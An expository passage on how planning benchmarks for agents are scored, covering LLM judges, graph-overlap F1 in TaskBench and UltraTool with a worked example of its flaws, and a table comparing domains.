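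Some benchmarks for physical tasks don't use coded checks. *Plan-Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench, has 699 samples about space, time and multi-step planning for robots and similar agents. A language model judges the answers, and it agreed with people on all 200 that they checked. By the 3/*n* rule, its true rate of disagreement on similar answers is probably below 1.5 percent. But the judge and the people may both overlook the same problem in a robot's plan, such as a blocked door, which a simulator would detect if it included the door.

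### Overlap with a reference graph

Many office tasks consist of a chain of software tools, in which each tool uses the output of an earlier one. Some benchmarks store the correct chain as a graph. Its nodes are the tools, and its links show which tool passes its output to which. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GNNVerifier*, use two such benchmarks, TaskBench and UltraTool, and score plans by how much they overlap with the stored graph:

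```
F1 = 2 × shared items / (items in the plan + items in the reference)
```

TaskBench scores nodes and links separately and also reports how often the whole graph matches exactly. On the benchmark's tasks about chains of AI models, GPT-4o scored 79.6 percent for nodes and 55.3 percent for links, and 34.2 percent of its graphs matched exactly.

Overlap with a reference plan can be a poor measure of whether a plan works. Suppose a user wants to crop a photo, turn it grey and save it. The reference plan loads the photo, then does those three steps in that order.

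| Plan | Works | Node F1 | Link F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order as the reference | yes | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Turns the photo grey, then crops it | yes | 1 | 0 | no |
| Forgets to save the photo | no | 0.86 | 0.80 | no |

The second plan produces the same photo as the reference but has none of the reference's links. The third plan produces nothing for the user, yet it gets a much higher link score.

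Hao, Li and colleagues also trained a verifier to find faults in plans, and with its help GPT-4o's exact matches with the stored graphs rose from 34.2 to 43.8 percent. To create faulty plans for training, they sometimes replaced a tool with a similar one that accepts the same kinds of input. If the substitute works equally well, the verifier learns to treat a working plan as a mistake. The higher score therefore shows only closer agreement with the stored graphs, and we would have to run the plans to learn how many more of them work.

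Sun and colleagues avoid this problem in Agent Planning Benchmark by grading a plan against the task's requirements. They don't count an unusual order of steps as an error if a language model judges the plan feasible. Code could do part of that judging by checking that every tool receives an input it can read. This check would accept both orders for the photo, and a further check for a saved file would reject the third plan.

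### What each domain offers

Anyone building a benchmark for another domain has to find out which parts of the travel design can become more exact there and which still depend on judgment.

| Domain | Exact simulator | Full database | Agreed unstated rules | Meaningful partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block puzzles | yes | yes, in the problem itself | none needed | cost compared with the best plan, if the plan works |
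| Shopping | yes, for prices and coupons | yes, in an invented catalogue | few, such as using the shopper's size | extra cost, if the cart meets the request |
| Deliveries and hospital beds | only for rules that someone has written down | yes in a test, but real wards and roads keep changing | some, from law and staff procedures | number of moves, if no safety rule is broken |
| Chains of software tools | yes, if the tools can be run safely | yes, for the list of tools | few | share of required results produced |
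| Travel | partly, for times and costs | yes, inside the sandbox | disputed | list of failed checks, beside the final pass rate |
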